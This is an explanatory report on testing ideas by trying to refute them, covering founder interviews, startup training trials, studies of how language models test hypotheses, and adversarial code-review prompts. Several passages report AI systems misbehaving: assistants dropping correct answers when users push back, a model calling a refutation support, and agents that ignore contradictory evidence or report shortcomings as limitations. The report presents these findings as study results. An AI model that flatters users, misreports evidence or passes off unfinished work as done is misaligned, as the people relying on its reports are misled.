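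Suppose the engineer at the online shop wants to start a company that warns small shops when their websites are about to fail. Her business depends on the belief that the owners lose enough from failures to spend money or time preventing them. The table shows two questions she might be tempted to ask and how she could rewrite them.

| Leading question | Rewritten question | An answer that would count against the idea |
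|---|---|---|
| "Would you pay £30 a month to know before your site went down?" | "When did your site last go down, and what did you do about it?" | "Last spring, for an hour. We waited for it to come back." |
| "Isn't it a pain to keep an eye on the site yourself?" | "How do you keep an eye on it now, what does that cost you, and what else have you tried?" | "I use something free. I've never looked for anything else." |

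Either leading question reveals which answer the questioner wants. The rewritten ones don't mention her idea, so an owner who wants to be kind can't tell which answer would please her. One discouraging answer rules out only one customer, so she should decide beforehand how many would make her give up. She might, for instance, give up if fewer than three of the first 15 owners have ever spent anything on the problem.

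### Compliments, promises and deposits

Fitzpatrick treats compliments as worthless and promises as little better. The first startup he worked for took "I would definitely buy that" as a commitment and lost about $10 million. Another time, a man told him he would definitely pay for a solution to a problem. Fitzpatrick asked how he had tried to solve it and learned that the man had never even searched online, although solutions existed.

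He gives more weight to what people are willing to give up or risk, such as spending a few weeks trying the product, risking their reputation by introducing the founder to their boss, or paying a deposit. Likelihood ratios show why. Suppose 90 percent of eventual buyers praise the engineer's service when she describes it, and so do 75 percent of those who won't buy it. Praise then has a ratio of 0.90/0.75 = 1.2, which is close to no evidence. If 30 percent of eventual buyers would pay a deposit now, and only 1 percent of the others would, a deposit has a ratio of 30.

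On the same figures, a refusal to pay has a ratio of 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71, so it is much weaker evidence against a sale than a deposit is for one. Fitzpatrick calls a refusal a strong negative result, which seems overstated for a product that barely exists. His rule that people who haven't looked for a solution won't buy one also seems too strong, because some of them may not have known that a solution was possible.

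His advice also rests on stories from companies he worked with. They show convincingly how founders fool themselves, but nobody counted how many good ideas would have failed the same questions. He does explain where interviews stop being useful. One founder spent three months asking farmers whether they would switch to a cheaper and more effective device for tracking their animals' fertility. They said they would equip the whole herd if he could build it, but he couldn't, and he could not have learned that from interviewing farmers.

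### Trials of teaching founders to test their ideas

In 2020 Arnaldo Camuffo and three colleagues published *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, a randomised trial with 116 Italian startups. All the founders attended ten sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether an idea was feasible. Half of the startups also learned to set out why their idea should work and to test the hypotheses that followed. The other half followed their own intuition about how to assess their idea. Over about a year, the startups with the extra training performed better and were more likely to change to a different idea, but were no more likely to drop out.

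*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) added three more trials, in Milan, Turin and London, bringing the total to 759 firms. Again both groups had the same number of sessions on the same topics, and each instructor taught both groups. Research assistants then phoned the founders about once a month, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London.

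Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2024), in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, illustrate the extra training with a founder who wants to build an online platform for laundries in Milan. She believes that laundries close before many customers finish work, that this matters most to two-career families, that these families would pay for longer hours, and that they would collect their clothes from a central point. She turns each belief into a prediction, for example that at least half of these families would like longer hours, and surveys a representative sample. She might find that they want longer hours but would rather have their clothes delivered to their homes. Because she tested each belief separately, she would then know which one to change. If she had launched the business first and had a slow month, she would have known only that something was wrong.

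The table compares the training's effects in the first trial, as Camuffo and colleagues re-estimated them, with its effects in all four trials combined. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training had no effect.

| Effect of the extra training | First trial, 116 firms | All four trials, 759 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dropping the idea | 3.5 points higher (p = 0.65) | 9.8 points higher (p = 0.001) |
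| Number of major changes of course | 0.26 more (p = 0.02) | 0.05 fewer (p = 0.49) |
| Revenue | €10,799 more (p = 0.13) | €6,999 more (p = 0.03) |

The effect on dropping ideas is the most convincing. It was positive in every trial, and it is large compared with the 34 percent of all firms that dropped their idea. Camuffo and colleagues say the 2020 trial also found more dropping, but their own re-estimate, like the original report, shows no clear difference.

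The 2020 result on changing course was not reproduced in its original form. Trained founders did not make more major changes (to what they offered or to whom) overall, but they were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. Camuffo and colleagues interpret this as a more focused search, in which a founder with a theory tries the most promising alternative first and doesn't keep switching. This explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the pattern, and they call for a more direct test.

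The revenue figure needs the most caution. Many firms earned nothing, the average was €15,754, and one firm's revenue rose by about €1.49 million. With roughly 380 firms in each group, that firm alone raises its group's average by about €3,900, more than half of the estimated effect. The founders also reported their own revenue.

None of these trials tested customer interviews by themselves, because both groups learned how to interview customers, run surveys and compare two versions of a product. The trials can show what founders gain by using such techniques to test stated hypotheses, but not whether founders who interview customers do better than those who don't. The training also changed founders' habits only modestly, raising the average score by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 5 for how far they relied on theories and tests.

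### Whether testing kills unusual ideas

Dropping more ideas helps only if the dropped ideas are bad. Critics of asking customers have long complained that customers judge a new product by what they already know, so a founder who listens to them will abandon anything unusual and end up with a bland compromise.

Fitzpatrick replies that customers should describe their problems and leave the solution to the founder. Some founders he knew were talking to finance workers who spent hours a day emailing each other about spreadsheets and wanted a better messaging tool. When the founders asked why they sent the emails, the workers said they needed to be certain everybody was using the latest version. The eventual product was closer to a shared folder than to a messaging tool. A founder who had only asked for opinions about a shared folder might have heard that people needed messaging.

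This reply works for an unusual solution to an existing problem, but it doesn't help much with a product that addresses no existing complaint. Fitzpatrick accepts this for video games, where nearly all the risk is whether the game is good, and says that such founders have to start building earlier and with less certainty. Coali and colleagues make a similar exception for ideas new to the world, where it may be impossible to collect useful evidence and better to rely on reasoning alone.

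They also looked for signs that training had made founders too critical, using the 382 founders from the 2017 Milan trial and the Turin trial. These founders are among the 759, so this doesn't separately confirm that training leads people to drop ideas. Trained founders lowered their estimates of their projects' value sooner than the others did, even for projects they kept. If trained founders had been dropping good projects, the ones they dropped should have been better than the ones the other founders dropped.

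Outside funding gave no sign of this, but the comparison could hardly have revealed a problem, because only one dropped project in each group had received any (1.2 percent of those dropped by trained founders and 1.6 percent of those dropped by the others). Two consultants at an Italian business incubator also scored 330 of the original pitches without knowing which founders had received the training. The projects that trained founders dropped did not score higher than those that the others dropped. This is somewhat better evidence, although the consultants' scores did not predict success very well. Projects that later attracted funding had averaged 40.4 out of 100, and the rest 37.1.

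Coali and colleagues followed up the projects about five years after the training, and their results are more persuasive. By then the untrained founders had dropped more of their projects overall, and a larger share of the trained founders' projects had become companies. Trained founders had also come up with more new ideas. So the training seems mainly to have brought forward decisions that many founders would have had to make anyway. However, these results are averages over all kinds of project, including many in food, fashion and leisure. The objection is about a few brilliant and very strange ideas, which could have been dropped early without affecting the averages.

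### Cross-examining a language model

A program can apply the Socratic method to a language model by asking it follow-up questions about its claims. In *LM vs LM* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues had one model make a factual claim and a second model, which could be another copy of the first, question it over several turns and then decide whether the claim was true. On four sets of factual questions, this detected false claims better than the simpler methods they tested, such as asking the model whether it was sure.

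Suppose a model claims that a novelist won a prize in 1954. Under further questioning, it gives her birth year as 1899 and her age when she won as 50. Those two answers put the prize in 1949 or 1950, so at least one of the three statements must be wrong. The examiner can't tell from the answers alone whether the prize date is wrong, so it may reject a true claim if it rejects the original one. It would do better to report the conflict and look up all three facts.

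Cross-examination can also pass a false claim. It depends on something like Vlastos's first assumption, that whoever holds a false belief also holds true ones that contradict it. That assumption is plausible when a model has made up a detail, because its other answers are unlikely to match. It is much less plausible when the model learned the mistake from many documents that repeat it, since its other answers may then be consistent with the mistake. A second model trained on the same documents may miss the mistake too.

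Questioning can also create contradictions. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that chat assistants often gave up correct answers when a user doubted them and asked whether they were sure. An examiner that treats every changed answer as a sign of error will reject sound claims that the model abandoned only under pressure. Neutral questions reduce this risk. The examiner can also ask each question in a fresh conversation, so that the model doesn't see the examiner's doubts or its own earlier answers.

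### Simulated customers

Some companies now ask language models to play customers, which is quicker and cheaper than finding real ones. But a model playing a shop owner has never owned a shop. When the engineer asks it the kind of question that works best on people, such as when its website last went down, it has to invent the answer.

In 2024 the Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that studies how people use websites and software, compared simulated users' answers about online courses with those of real people it had interviewed. In the simulated answers, the users had finished their courses, while the real people admitted to abandoning some of theirs. The simulated answers were also more enthusiastic about discussion forums. The comparison was informal, but it shows that asking about past behaviour, Fitzpatrick's main protection against flattery, can fail when a model plays the user.

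Simulated customers don't always agree too readily, and their answers depend heavily on how the researcher asks. In 2025 Benjamin Maier and colleagues used models to imitate the 9,300 responses that real people had given to 57 surveys about personal care products. When the models had to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a product, their ratings clustered too closely around the middle of the scale. The researchers then let the models answer in their own words and converted each answer into a rating by comparing it with a set of reference sentences. These ratings were spread out much like those of real people, and they ranked the products nearly as consistently as a repeat of the human survey would have.

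But Maier and colleagues compared the models' answers with what people said they would buy, so a model that matched people perfectly would also reproduce the polite promises that Fitzpatrick tells founders to ignore. Personal care products are also familiar, and the models' training data probably included many opinions about them, so the result is a poor guide to how the models would respond to an unusual product.

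The engineer could measure the problem before relying on simulated shop owners. She could describe to them some services that failed for lack of customers after the model's training cutoff and some that succeeded, and count how many of each they offer to buy. If they offer to buy the failures as often as the successes, their offers to buy her own service have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

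## Whether language models look for evidence against their own guesses

An automated reviewer usually works from a guess, for example that a proof fails at a certain line or that a program is safe. To correct a wrong guess, the reviewer has to propose a test that could refute it, recognise when the result does refute it, and then change the guess. A model can be good at one of these steps and bad at another, and most experiments measure only one or two of them.

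### The number task for models

Jhaveri and colleagues describe two earlier studies that gave models a puzzle like Wason's. In 2024 Eryk Banatt and colleagues let models test up to 30 sets of three numbers before guessing a hidden rule. The best model found the rule in 26 percent of 50 games. In 2025 Daniel O'Leary ran a small study with two guesses per session and judged how similar the guesses were. Neither study measured whether the models' tests could have proved their guesses wrong.

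In the version that Jhaveri and colleagues ran, the model receives three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as −9, 55, −71. In each of 45 rounds, it guesses the rule, proposes three numbers of its own and is told whether they fit. It is never told whether its guess is right. The starting numbers above fit at least four rules: all odd, largest in the middle, mixed signs, and at least one multiple of 3. The researchers used 20 starting sets and paired each with four hidden rules, one per game, for 80 games in total. A game counts as solved if any of the model's guesses matches the rule.

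The eleven reported results come from eight models, because three played both with and without a thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table gives the percentage of games solved, first with the plain instructions and then with two instructions borrowed from studies of people. The test ratio is the number of negative tests for each positive one.

| Model | Test ratio, plain | Solved, plain | Solved, think in opposites | Solved, track two rules |
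|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without thinking mode* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.72 | 23 | 29 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 33 | 36 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.37 | 21 | 38 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 11 | 16 | 14 |
| *With thinking mode* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 21 | 36 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.19 | 34 | 48 | 58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.14 | 41 | 61 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.32 | 35 | 46 | 50 |
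| QwQ-32B | 0.36 | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 73 | 78 | 78 |

With the plain instructions, every ratio is below 1, so all the models ran more positive tests than negative ones, as most of Wason's students did. GPT-4o solved 11 percent of the games, and in each game it solved, its opening guess, made before any test, was already right, so testing did not help it solve any games.

Thinking mode raised the success of all three Qwen models while their test ratios fell, so it must have helped in some way other than more negative testing. The models may have chosen better positive tests, because in this version a positive test can often refute a guess. Suppose the starting set is −1, −81, −91, the hidden rule is "all end in 1" and the model guesses "descending". The set 9, 5, 2 is a positive test of that guess, and it gets a no, which refutes the guess. The test ratio wouldn't show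 an improvement in the choice of positive tests, because it records only what kind of test a model ran.

### Two instructions borrowed from human studies

The model thinks in opposites by picking a feature of the example and trying a set with the opposite feature, much like the people in the training study by Branchini and her colleagues. Tracking two rules requires it to describe both the sets that fit and the sets that don't, as in Tweney's experiment with "DAX" and "MED".

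The thinking models' success rate rose from 42 to 56 percent, averaged over both instructions. Jhaveri and colleagues report this improvement in their summary, but it excludes the models without a thinking mode. For those models, thinking in opposites raised the average from 19 to 25 percent, but tracking two rules lowered it to 13. Qwen3-32B dropped from 33 to 10 percent and, like GPT-4o, solved only the games in which its first guess was right. Perhaps tracking two rules is too hard for a model without a thinking mode, though the experiment didn't test this.

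The two instructions also helped with different rules. On rules about signs, such as "all negative", Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 40 percent of the games with the plain instructions, 40 percent when told to think in opposites and 93 percent when told to track two rules. On rules about odd and even numbers, tracking two rules lowered its success rate from 87 to 53 percent. Each figure comes from only 15 games.

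Across models and instructions, a higher ratio of negative tests went with more success, but this doesn't show that the instructions worked by producing more negative tests. A game counts as solved if any guess matches the rule, so an instruction that makes a model change its guess more often also gives it more chances to succeed.

A follow-up experiment gives another reason for doubt. Jhaveri and colleagues gave three thinking models a list of the possible rules and allowed four tests. The instruction to think in opposites roughly doubled the test ratio of the two larger models, from 0.87 to 1.91 and from 1.00 to 2.05. But the first model's success rate stayed at 79 percent, and the second's rose only from 77 to 79 percent. The smallest model's rose from 69 to 78 percent. The researchers think the task had become too easy for strategy to matter much, but about a fifth of the games were still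 unsolved. The instruction may instead help mainly by suggesting new hypotheses, which the list already supplied. That would fit the successful student in Wason's study, who kept coming up with other ideas.

### Training the habit into a model

An instruction works only when someone includes it, so the researchers tried to make the habit permanent through training. They recorded the tests that Qwen3 models proposed when told to think in opposites, then trained the same models to propose those tests when given only the plain instructions. The 72,000 training examples used different rules from the final games.

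The researchers tested the trained models on two other tasks. In one, a machine switches on depending on which objects are on it, and the model has to work out which of four or eight objects matter and how they combine. The other used hard competition mathematics problems. Whenever the model got one wrong, they told it so and let it try again, up to five times.

| Percentage solved, plain instructions | 8B before | 8B after | 32B before | 32B after |
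|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number task | 21 | 35 | 41 | 64* |
| Machine and objects | 32 | 34 | 57 | 77* |
| Mathematics, AIME 2025 | 33 | 60* | 73 | 80 |
| Mathematics, Beyond AIME | 30 | 40* | 52 | 54 |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.)

The training carried over unevenly. The large model improved significantly only on the machine, and the small model only on the mathematics, where the large model had less room to improve. On the machine, telling the untrained large model to think in opposites worked better than the training, with 86 percent solved. The training therefore looks most useful where nobody can edit the instructions.

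The mathematics result also reveals little about whether models look for counter-evidence, because the researchers supplied the refutation and the model only had to try something different.

When the small model learned from the large model's tests in opposites, its success rate on the number task rose from 21 to 59 percent. But it still reached 44 percent when it learned from the large model's ordinary tests, which did not significantly change its test ratio. More than half of the improvement therefore came from imitating a better model.

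### Word games that reward negative tests

Whether a negative test is the right choice depends on how the current guess relates to the truth, and the number task didn't track that relation. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses games in which the first guess is nearly always too narrow. The model is given three words from a narrow category, such as "relay", "primary coil" and "solenoid", which are all electrical devices. The hidden rule is a much broader category, in this case "artifact", or anything people have made. On each of 20 turns, the model either tests three words of its own and states its current guess, or submits an answer. After each test, it is told whether all three words fit the rule.

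Twelve models played 100 games each. They were three GPT-5 models and the two open GPT-OSS models from OpenAI, plus one model each from the DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax, Llama, Mistral, Kimi and GLM families. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75 percent of its games, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68 percent. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 41 percent, the most of any model that did not reason before answering, and GPT-5-Nano solved 12 percent.

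Positive tests made up 27 percent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, and between 66 and 82 percent of the tests run by the models that did not reason first. Across the twelve models, those with a larger share of positive tests tended to succeed less (correlation −0.78).

Much of that strong correlation comes from the design of the games. As in Wason's puzzle, only a negative test can refute a guess that is too narrow, and for eleven of the twelve models the guess was too narrow in more than half of the test turns. So the correlation shows that models did better when they ran the kind of test that suited the game. Bertolazzi and colleagues, citing Klayman and Ha, are careful not to claim that negative tests are always better. If the hidden rules had been narrow and the models' guesses too broad, the correlation might well have had the opposite sign.

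A model's success may also affect how it tests its guesses. GPT-5.2-Chat ran positive tests 20 percent of the time in games it won and 50 percent of the time in games it lost. But in lost games, models more often held guesses that only partly overlapped the rule, and a positive test can refute such a guess. Some of the extra positive tests may therefore have been a reasonable response to having already gone wrong.

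Models can do very well at discovering rules in a different game. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, a study from the AI company Hugging Face, used a card game in which the player works out a secret rule, such as "only red cards", from which cards the game accepts. GPT-5.2 Pro eventually solved 97 percent of its rounds. After reaching the right rule, it waited an average of 4.6 turns before committing to an answer. The game deducts points for delay, but outside a game a few more tests at that stage could be good practice. Louapre didn't analyse which cards the models chose, so we can't tell from the scores whether GPT-5.2 Pro was trying to disprove its rule or only to confirm it.

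Most of the other models were badly overconfident. When they estimated an 80 percent chance of being right, they were often right only about 20 percent of the time. An equally overconfident reviewer would stop testing too early, whichever kind of test it used.

A model may also avoid hard tests if it thinks of a doubt and checks it in the same step. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) cites earlier work which found that models then tend to raise only doubts they expect to settle easily. The paper proposes a remedy similar to preregistration, in which the model writes down what a change should achieve and how it could fail before making the change or looking at anything new.

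The models in the number task date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest models in the word games, such as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, date from early 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, so the success rates above probably understate what current models can do. It is unclear whether the habits behind those rates have changed. The best recent evidence comes from experiments on how models use evidence they already have.

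### Recognising a refutation

In one of the games it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat ran excellent early tests but didn't make good use of them. The game began with the relay, the coil and the solenoid. The model tried components without coils, then a gear, a spring and a pulley, and both sets fitted. On turn 10 it tested "rock, tree, river" to see whether the things had to be man-made, and they didn't fit. It then answered "man-made components of engineered systems", which was slightly too narrow.

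After that answer failed, the model guessed that the words had to contain the letter "o", and tested "chair", "car" and "computer". The set fitted the hidden rule, which refuted the guess because neither "chair" nor "car" contains an "o". The model submitted "contains the letter 'o'" anyway, claiming that all three words did, and so treated the refutation as support.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, studied the same problem with newer models and real biological data. They took 18 questions that a dataset could answer, then removed the evidence for the correct answer in some versions of each dataset and edited the data to support a different answer in others. A model that responds to evidence should change or qualify its answer when the evidence is removed, and switch to the new answer when the data support it.

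The three Claude models tested were right 95 percent of the time on the original data. But they were right 83 percent of the time with no data, because much of the biology was already in their training data. When the data pointed to a different answer, they gave the new answer in 61 percent of runs and the original answer in 30 percent. Only 41 percent of all runs gave the right answer on the original data and also responded properly to both changes.

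Stronger models did not do better. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three, followed reversed evidence in 72 percent of runs, compared with 59 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 52 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. The models' prior knowledge seems to explain this. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in the ten questions about genes with meaningless labels, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 percent, so the models were able to read the data.

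However, keeping the original answer isn't always a mistake. Suppose a model is 99 percent sure of a textbook fact and then sees data that are 20 times as likely if the fact is false. Its odds should fall from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1, which leaves it 83 percent sure. In this case the textbook was right, because the researchers had doctored the data. The model should still report the conflict, but most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned one. A reviewer that works this way would pass a paper with a familiar conclusion whatever the paper's data showed.

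Sometimes the model reported the problem and then disregarded it. In one run, the researchers had deleted the correct gene from the data. The model noted that the gene was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left". That is a sensible way to answer a multiple-choice question, and Zhang and Li found that adding an option for insufficient data more than halved the credit models earned when the evidence had been deleted. The added option had no comparable effect when the data had been reversed. An automated reviewer should at least be able to answer that the evidence is inconclusive.

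### Revising afterwards

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied whole investigations by running GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific fields. One such task was identifying the ions in a solution. A language model then labelled the steps in the written records with categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence and change of belief.

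| What the record contained | Share of records |
|---|---|
| A hypothesis with no test designed for it | 53% |
| A result that the model collected and did not use | 68% |
| No change of belief at any point | 71% |
| A change of belief prompted by a refutation | 26% |

The last figure includes runs in which nothing was refuted, and a model whose first idea was right had nothing to revise, so it does not mean that models ignored 74 percent of refutations. Some of the tasks also only required following a known procedure. On the tasks that depended on testing hypotheses, the share of records with an unused result was somewhat lower, at 60 percent, but the share with an untested hypothesis was higher, at 63 percent. The labelling model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the three models under study.

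Ríos-García and colleagues found that the software around a model made little difference to its success. It accounted for 1.5 percent of the explained variation, compared with 41.4 percent for the model's reasoning ability. They compared two general ways of connecting a model to its tools, and neither was designed to make the model look for refutations. Their result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the number task, where one paragraph of instructions helped a good deal.

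A language model can run many tests without ever recording a change in its beliefs. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that worked from a plan spent 83 percent of its steps on tests and none on updating a stated belief. It may have changed its mind without writing it down, but then a person checking its work couldn't tell which result had changed which belief. The agent did make explicit revisions under a protocol that required it to record its beliefs and link every change to a piece of evidence.

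A model may write down a problem and still not act on it. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave agents open research problems. Some accepted results despite contradictory evidence. Others recognised that their work fell short, but listed the shortcomings as limitations and submitted the report instead of changing the method or starting again.

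## Setting an automated reviewer the task of refuting a claim

A request to "review this" leaves the reviewer to decide what the work claims, which faults matter and when to stop looking. Asking it to refute a particular claim settles the first question and gives it something definite to produce.

Suppose the engineer at the online shop has written a function that finds the lowest price in a customer's basket.

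```python
def lowest_price(prices):
    lowest = 0
    for price in prices:
        if lowest == 0 or price < lowest:
            lowest = price
    return lowest
```

For prices of 5, 3 and 8, it correctly returns 3. If she asks a model to review it, the model might reply that Python already has a function for this, that the code needs a comment, and that an empty basket gives 0, which could confuse people. These remarks are fair but don't show whether the function works correctly.

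She could write this instead: "For every basket that has at least one item and no negative prices, this function returns the lowest price. Try to show that this is false." Now the reviewer has to look for a permitted basket that gets a wrong answer. The code uses 0 to mean "no price seen yet", so an obvious basket to try is one with a free gift, where 0 is a real price. For prices of 0 and 5, the function stores the 0, treats it as "no price seen yet", and replaces it with 5, although the right answer is 0.

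Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, define claims and counterexamples in a way that fits this case. A claim has conditions C and a proposition P, and it is true if

C(x) ⇒ P(x) for every input x.

A counterexample is an input x\* for which C(x\*) is true and P(x\*) is false, so anyone checking one has to check both. The basket with prices 0 and 5 meets the conditions and gets the wrong answer, so it refutes the claim. The empty basket doesn't meet the conditions, so the remark about it doesn't refute the claim, though it may be useful.

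*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) describes a contest program that had to build a list of numbers within given limits. The program used 0 to mark a missing lower limit, although 0 was also a legal limit. It had passed every official test, but an automated reviewer broke it with an input of three short lines.

### What to put in the instructions

The five steps from the start of this report turn into instructions without much change. For code, they could read:

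1. List the claims that the work makes, each with its conditions. Mark any claim that you had to infer.
2. Before running or searching anything, write down what would show each claim to be false.
3. Look for these kinds of failure: wrong results, ways around a security check, and bad behaviour when another system stops responding.
4. Report an objection only with a counterexample that someone else can run, or a passage that contradicts the claim. List other doubts separately, each with the check that would settle it.
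5. If you find nothing, say so. In either case, state what you examined and what you left out.

The third instruction matters because different kinds of failure call for different tests of the same code. Suppose the shop has a check that blocks fraudulent orders. Someone looking for wrong results would test it with orders known to be fraudulent. Someone looking for ways around it would try to place an order that skips the check. Someone thinking about failures elsewhere would switch off the service the check relies on, to see whether the shop lets every order through.

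The security firm Trail of Bits divides the work in a similar way in its reviewer for C programs. One agent first lists the parts of the program and works out which classes of bug could occur in it. Between 4 and 14 agents then review the code. Any such list may leave out some kinds of failure, so it seems sensible to let one reviewer look for anything.

Requiring a working counterexample excludes some correct diagnoses, and Deng and colleagues' results make it possible to estimate how many. Three competitive programmers judged 400 diagnoses by a reviewer the researchers had trained. Where the reviewer had supplied a counterexample and the program could run, the counterexample worked for 72 percent of the correct diagnoses and 10 percent of the wrong or empty ones. A working counterexample proves that the program is faulty, even if the explanation beside it is wrong. But a rule that rejected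 every objection without a working counterexample would have excluded more than a quarter of the correct diagnoses, which is why the fourth instruction provides for a separate list of doubts.

It is easy to forget to tell the reviewer that it may find nothing wrong, and some prompts that developers share online require at least one issue. A reviewer given such a prompt has to object whether or not the claim is true, so its objection has a likelihood ratio of 1, like an appointed devil's advocate's, and only the evidence that comes with it can count.

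*Adversarial Review*, a prompt that one developer wrote for checking finished changes to his software, comes close to this. It tells the reviewer to assume that the change is "secretly broken". The developer has run it dozens of times, and the reviewer has always found something. Every change may have been faulty, and the prompt does ask for reproducible findings. Running it on a few changes that people have already checked thoroughly would test whether the reviewer can report that it found nothing.

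The last instruction, to record what the reviewer left out, keeps readers from mistaking a search that found nothing for a complete one. One practitioner searched a large archive for certain terms, found none and wrote in the documentation that they were "verified absent". The practitioner had searched only where they expected the terms to be, and a reviewer told to refute the claim found examples within minutes. Trail of Bits counts skipped files in the reviewer's totals, as "a visible coverage hole, not silence".

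### The adversarial command in Codex

On March 31, 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets people working in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, send their changes to OpenAI's agent, Codex, for review. *codex-plugin-cc* (2026) describes an ordinary review command, `/codex:review`, which reads the changes without editing them, and `/codex:adversarial-review`, a "steerable challenge review" that questions design decisions and the assumptions behind them. OpenAI's forum post, *Introducing Codex Plugin for Claude Code*, calls the adversarial review "more skeptical".

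Being sceptical about a design is different from refuting a claim. Codex might object that the shop should store each basket's lowest price instead of working it out every time. That may be the objection the engineer needs, but no single basket could prove it right or wrong, so somebody has to weigh it. Since she can steer the command, she could also give it the claim about `lowest_price` and ask for a basket that disproves the claim. OpenAI's post has no figures on how many real faults either command finds or how many false ones it reports.

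OpenAI's separate security review for Codex emphasizes evidence more. It is meant to validate suspected security faults before reporting them, and to link each finding to the changed code or to files that directly support it.

### Demonstrated, refuted or unresolved

The practitioner who had written "verified absent" later gave a panel of reviewers software to review that guards against unsafe changes. People and models had already reviewed it over months of use. The panel raised 29 objections, and checking them confirmed five holes. One involved a file name containing a quotation mark, and another let a change through if it arrived as a renamed file.

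Five out of 29 is a precision of 17 percent if the other 24 objections were all wrong, but some may have been unresolved. The practitioner keeps track by recording each objection as demonstrated, refuted or unresolved. The engineer could do the same with three objections to her function.

| Objection | What the check found | Record |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the wrong answer for prices 0 and 5 | It returns 5 instead of 0 | Demonstrated |
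| It gives the wrong answer for prices 5 and 0 | It returns 0, which is right | Refuted for this basket |
| It fails because the website sends prices as text | The reviewer did not have the website's code | Unresolved; read the code that calls the function |

The second and third rows are easy to confuse. If a checker tries to reproduce a fault and can't, the objection may be wrong, or the checker may have used a different version of the program or left out a step. The failed attempt refutes the objection only if the test would have shown the fault had it existed.

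An unresolved objection can be a good reason to hold back a release. If a shop requires evidence that its fraud check works and nobody can run the test, the shop can delay the release without concluding that the check is broken.

Someone also has to act on the record. In UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of course slides, the model that wrote the code must answer every numbered finding exactly once. It can make the change, dispute the finding with evidence, investigate further or acknowledge a minor point. A missing or repeated number makes the answer invalid, so the model can't skip a finding unnoticed. The number of rounds is limited, and any serious disagreement that remains after the last one goes to a person. Stopping at the limit does not count as approval. The slides use a second model as the reviewer, which a later section discusses.

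### How often models find a counterexample

In early 2025, models were very bad at finding inputs that prove a program wrong. Sinha and colleagues collected 324 wrong programs from the contest site Codeforces, each for a different problem. They left out programs that random inputs could break, so that a model would have to work out what was wrong. The model saw the problem and the wrong program, and had to write a short script that printed a failing input. A validator checked that the input was legal, and the researchers compared the program's output with a correct solution's.

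The best models broke fewer than 9 percent of the programs. One of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, could have solved about 48 percent of the same problems from scratch, judging by its contest rating. Letting it run code didn't help. Showing it a correct solution raised its success only from 8.6 to 9.3 percent, so not knowing the right answer wasn't its main problem.

Current models are far better. Deng and colleagues tested several of them on two newer collections. One contains only faulty programs, which Xu, Zhou and colleagues gathered from a Chinese contest site for *Beyond Problem Solving* (2026). The other has 900 programs for American contest problems, a third of them correct.

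| Percentage | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3.6-35B, able to run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs broken, both collections | 82 | 76 | 16 | 41 |
| Faulty programs broken that had passed the site's standard tests | 77 | 67 | 11 | 31 |
| Correct programs accepted, harder problems | 80 | 68 | 25 | 61 |

The rise from 9 to 82 percent somewhat overstates the progress, because the collections differ from the 2025 one, which the random-input filter made harder. The second row is more comparable, because the 2025 collection also included programs that had passed all the organisers' tests before another contestant broke them. The two best models of the time succeeded on about 4 percent of those. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also had to answer in one go, without running any code. Being able to run code more than doubled the success rate of the much smaller Qwen model.

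The last row is less encouraging. On the harder problems, GPT-5.5 failed to accept a fifth of the correct programs, and Claude Opus 4.8 a third. A reviewer that gave only verdicts would pass these false rejections on to the author. But no legal input can break a correct program, so anyone who runs the supposed counterexample and knows the right output will find that it doesn't refute the program.

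Outside a contest, the hard part is knowing the right output, because an ordinary software project lacks the correct solutions that Deng and colleagues had for every problem. A person can work out the right output for an input as small as 0 and 5, so it is worth asking the reviewer for the smallest counterexample it can find.

In mathematics, a formal proof can replace a test run. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes a system in which one model proposes a counterexample to a mathematical statement and a second model tries to write a formal proof that the counterexample works.

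### POPPER: refutation with noisy data

Few scientific claims can be refuted by one clean counterexample. For example, the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal, is too general to test directly, and any data that bear on it will be noisy. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system for evaluating such claims that is named after the philosopher Karl Popper.

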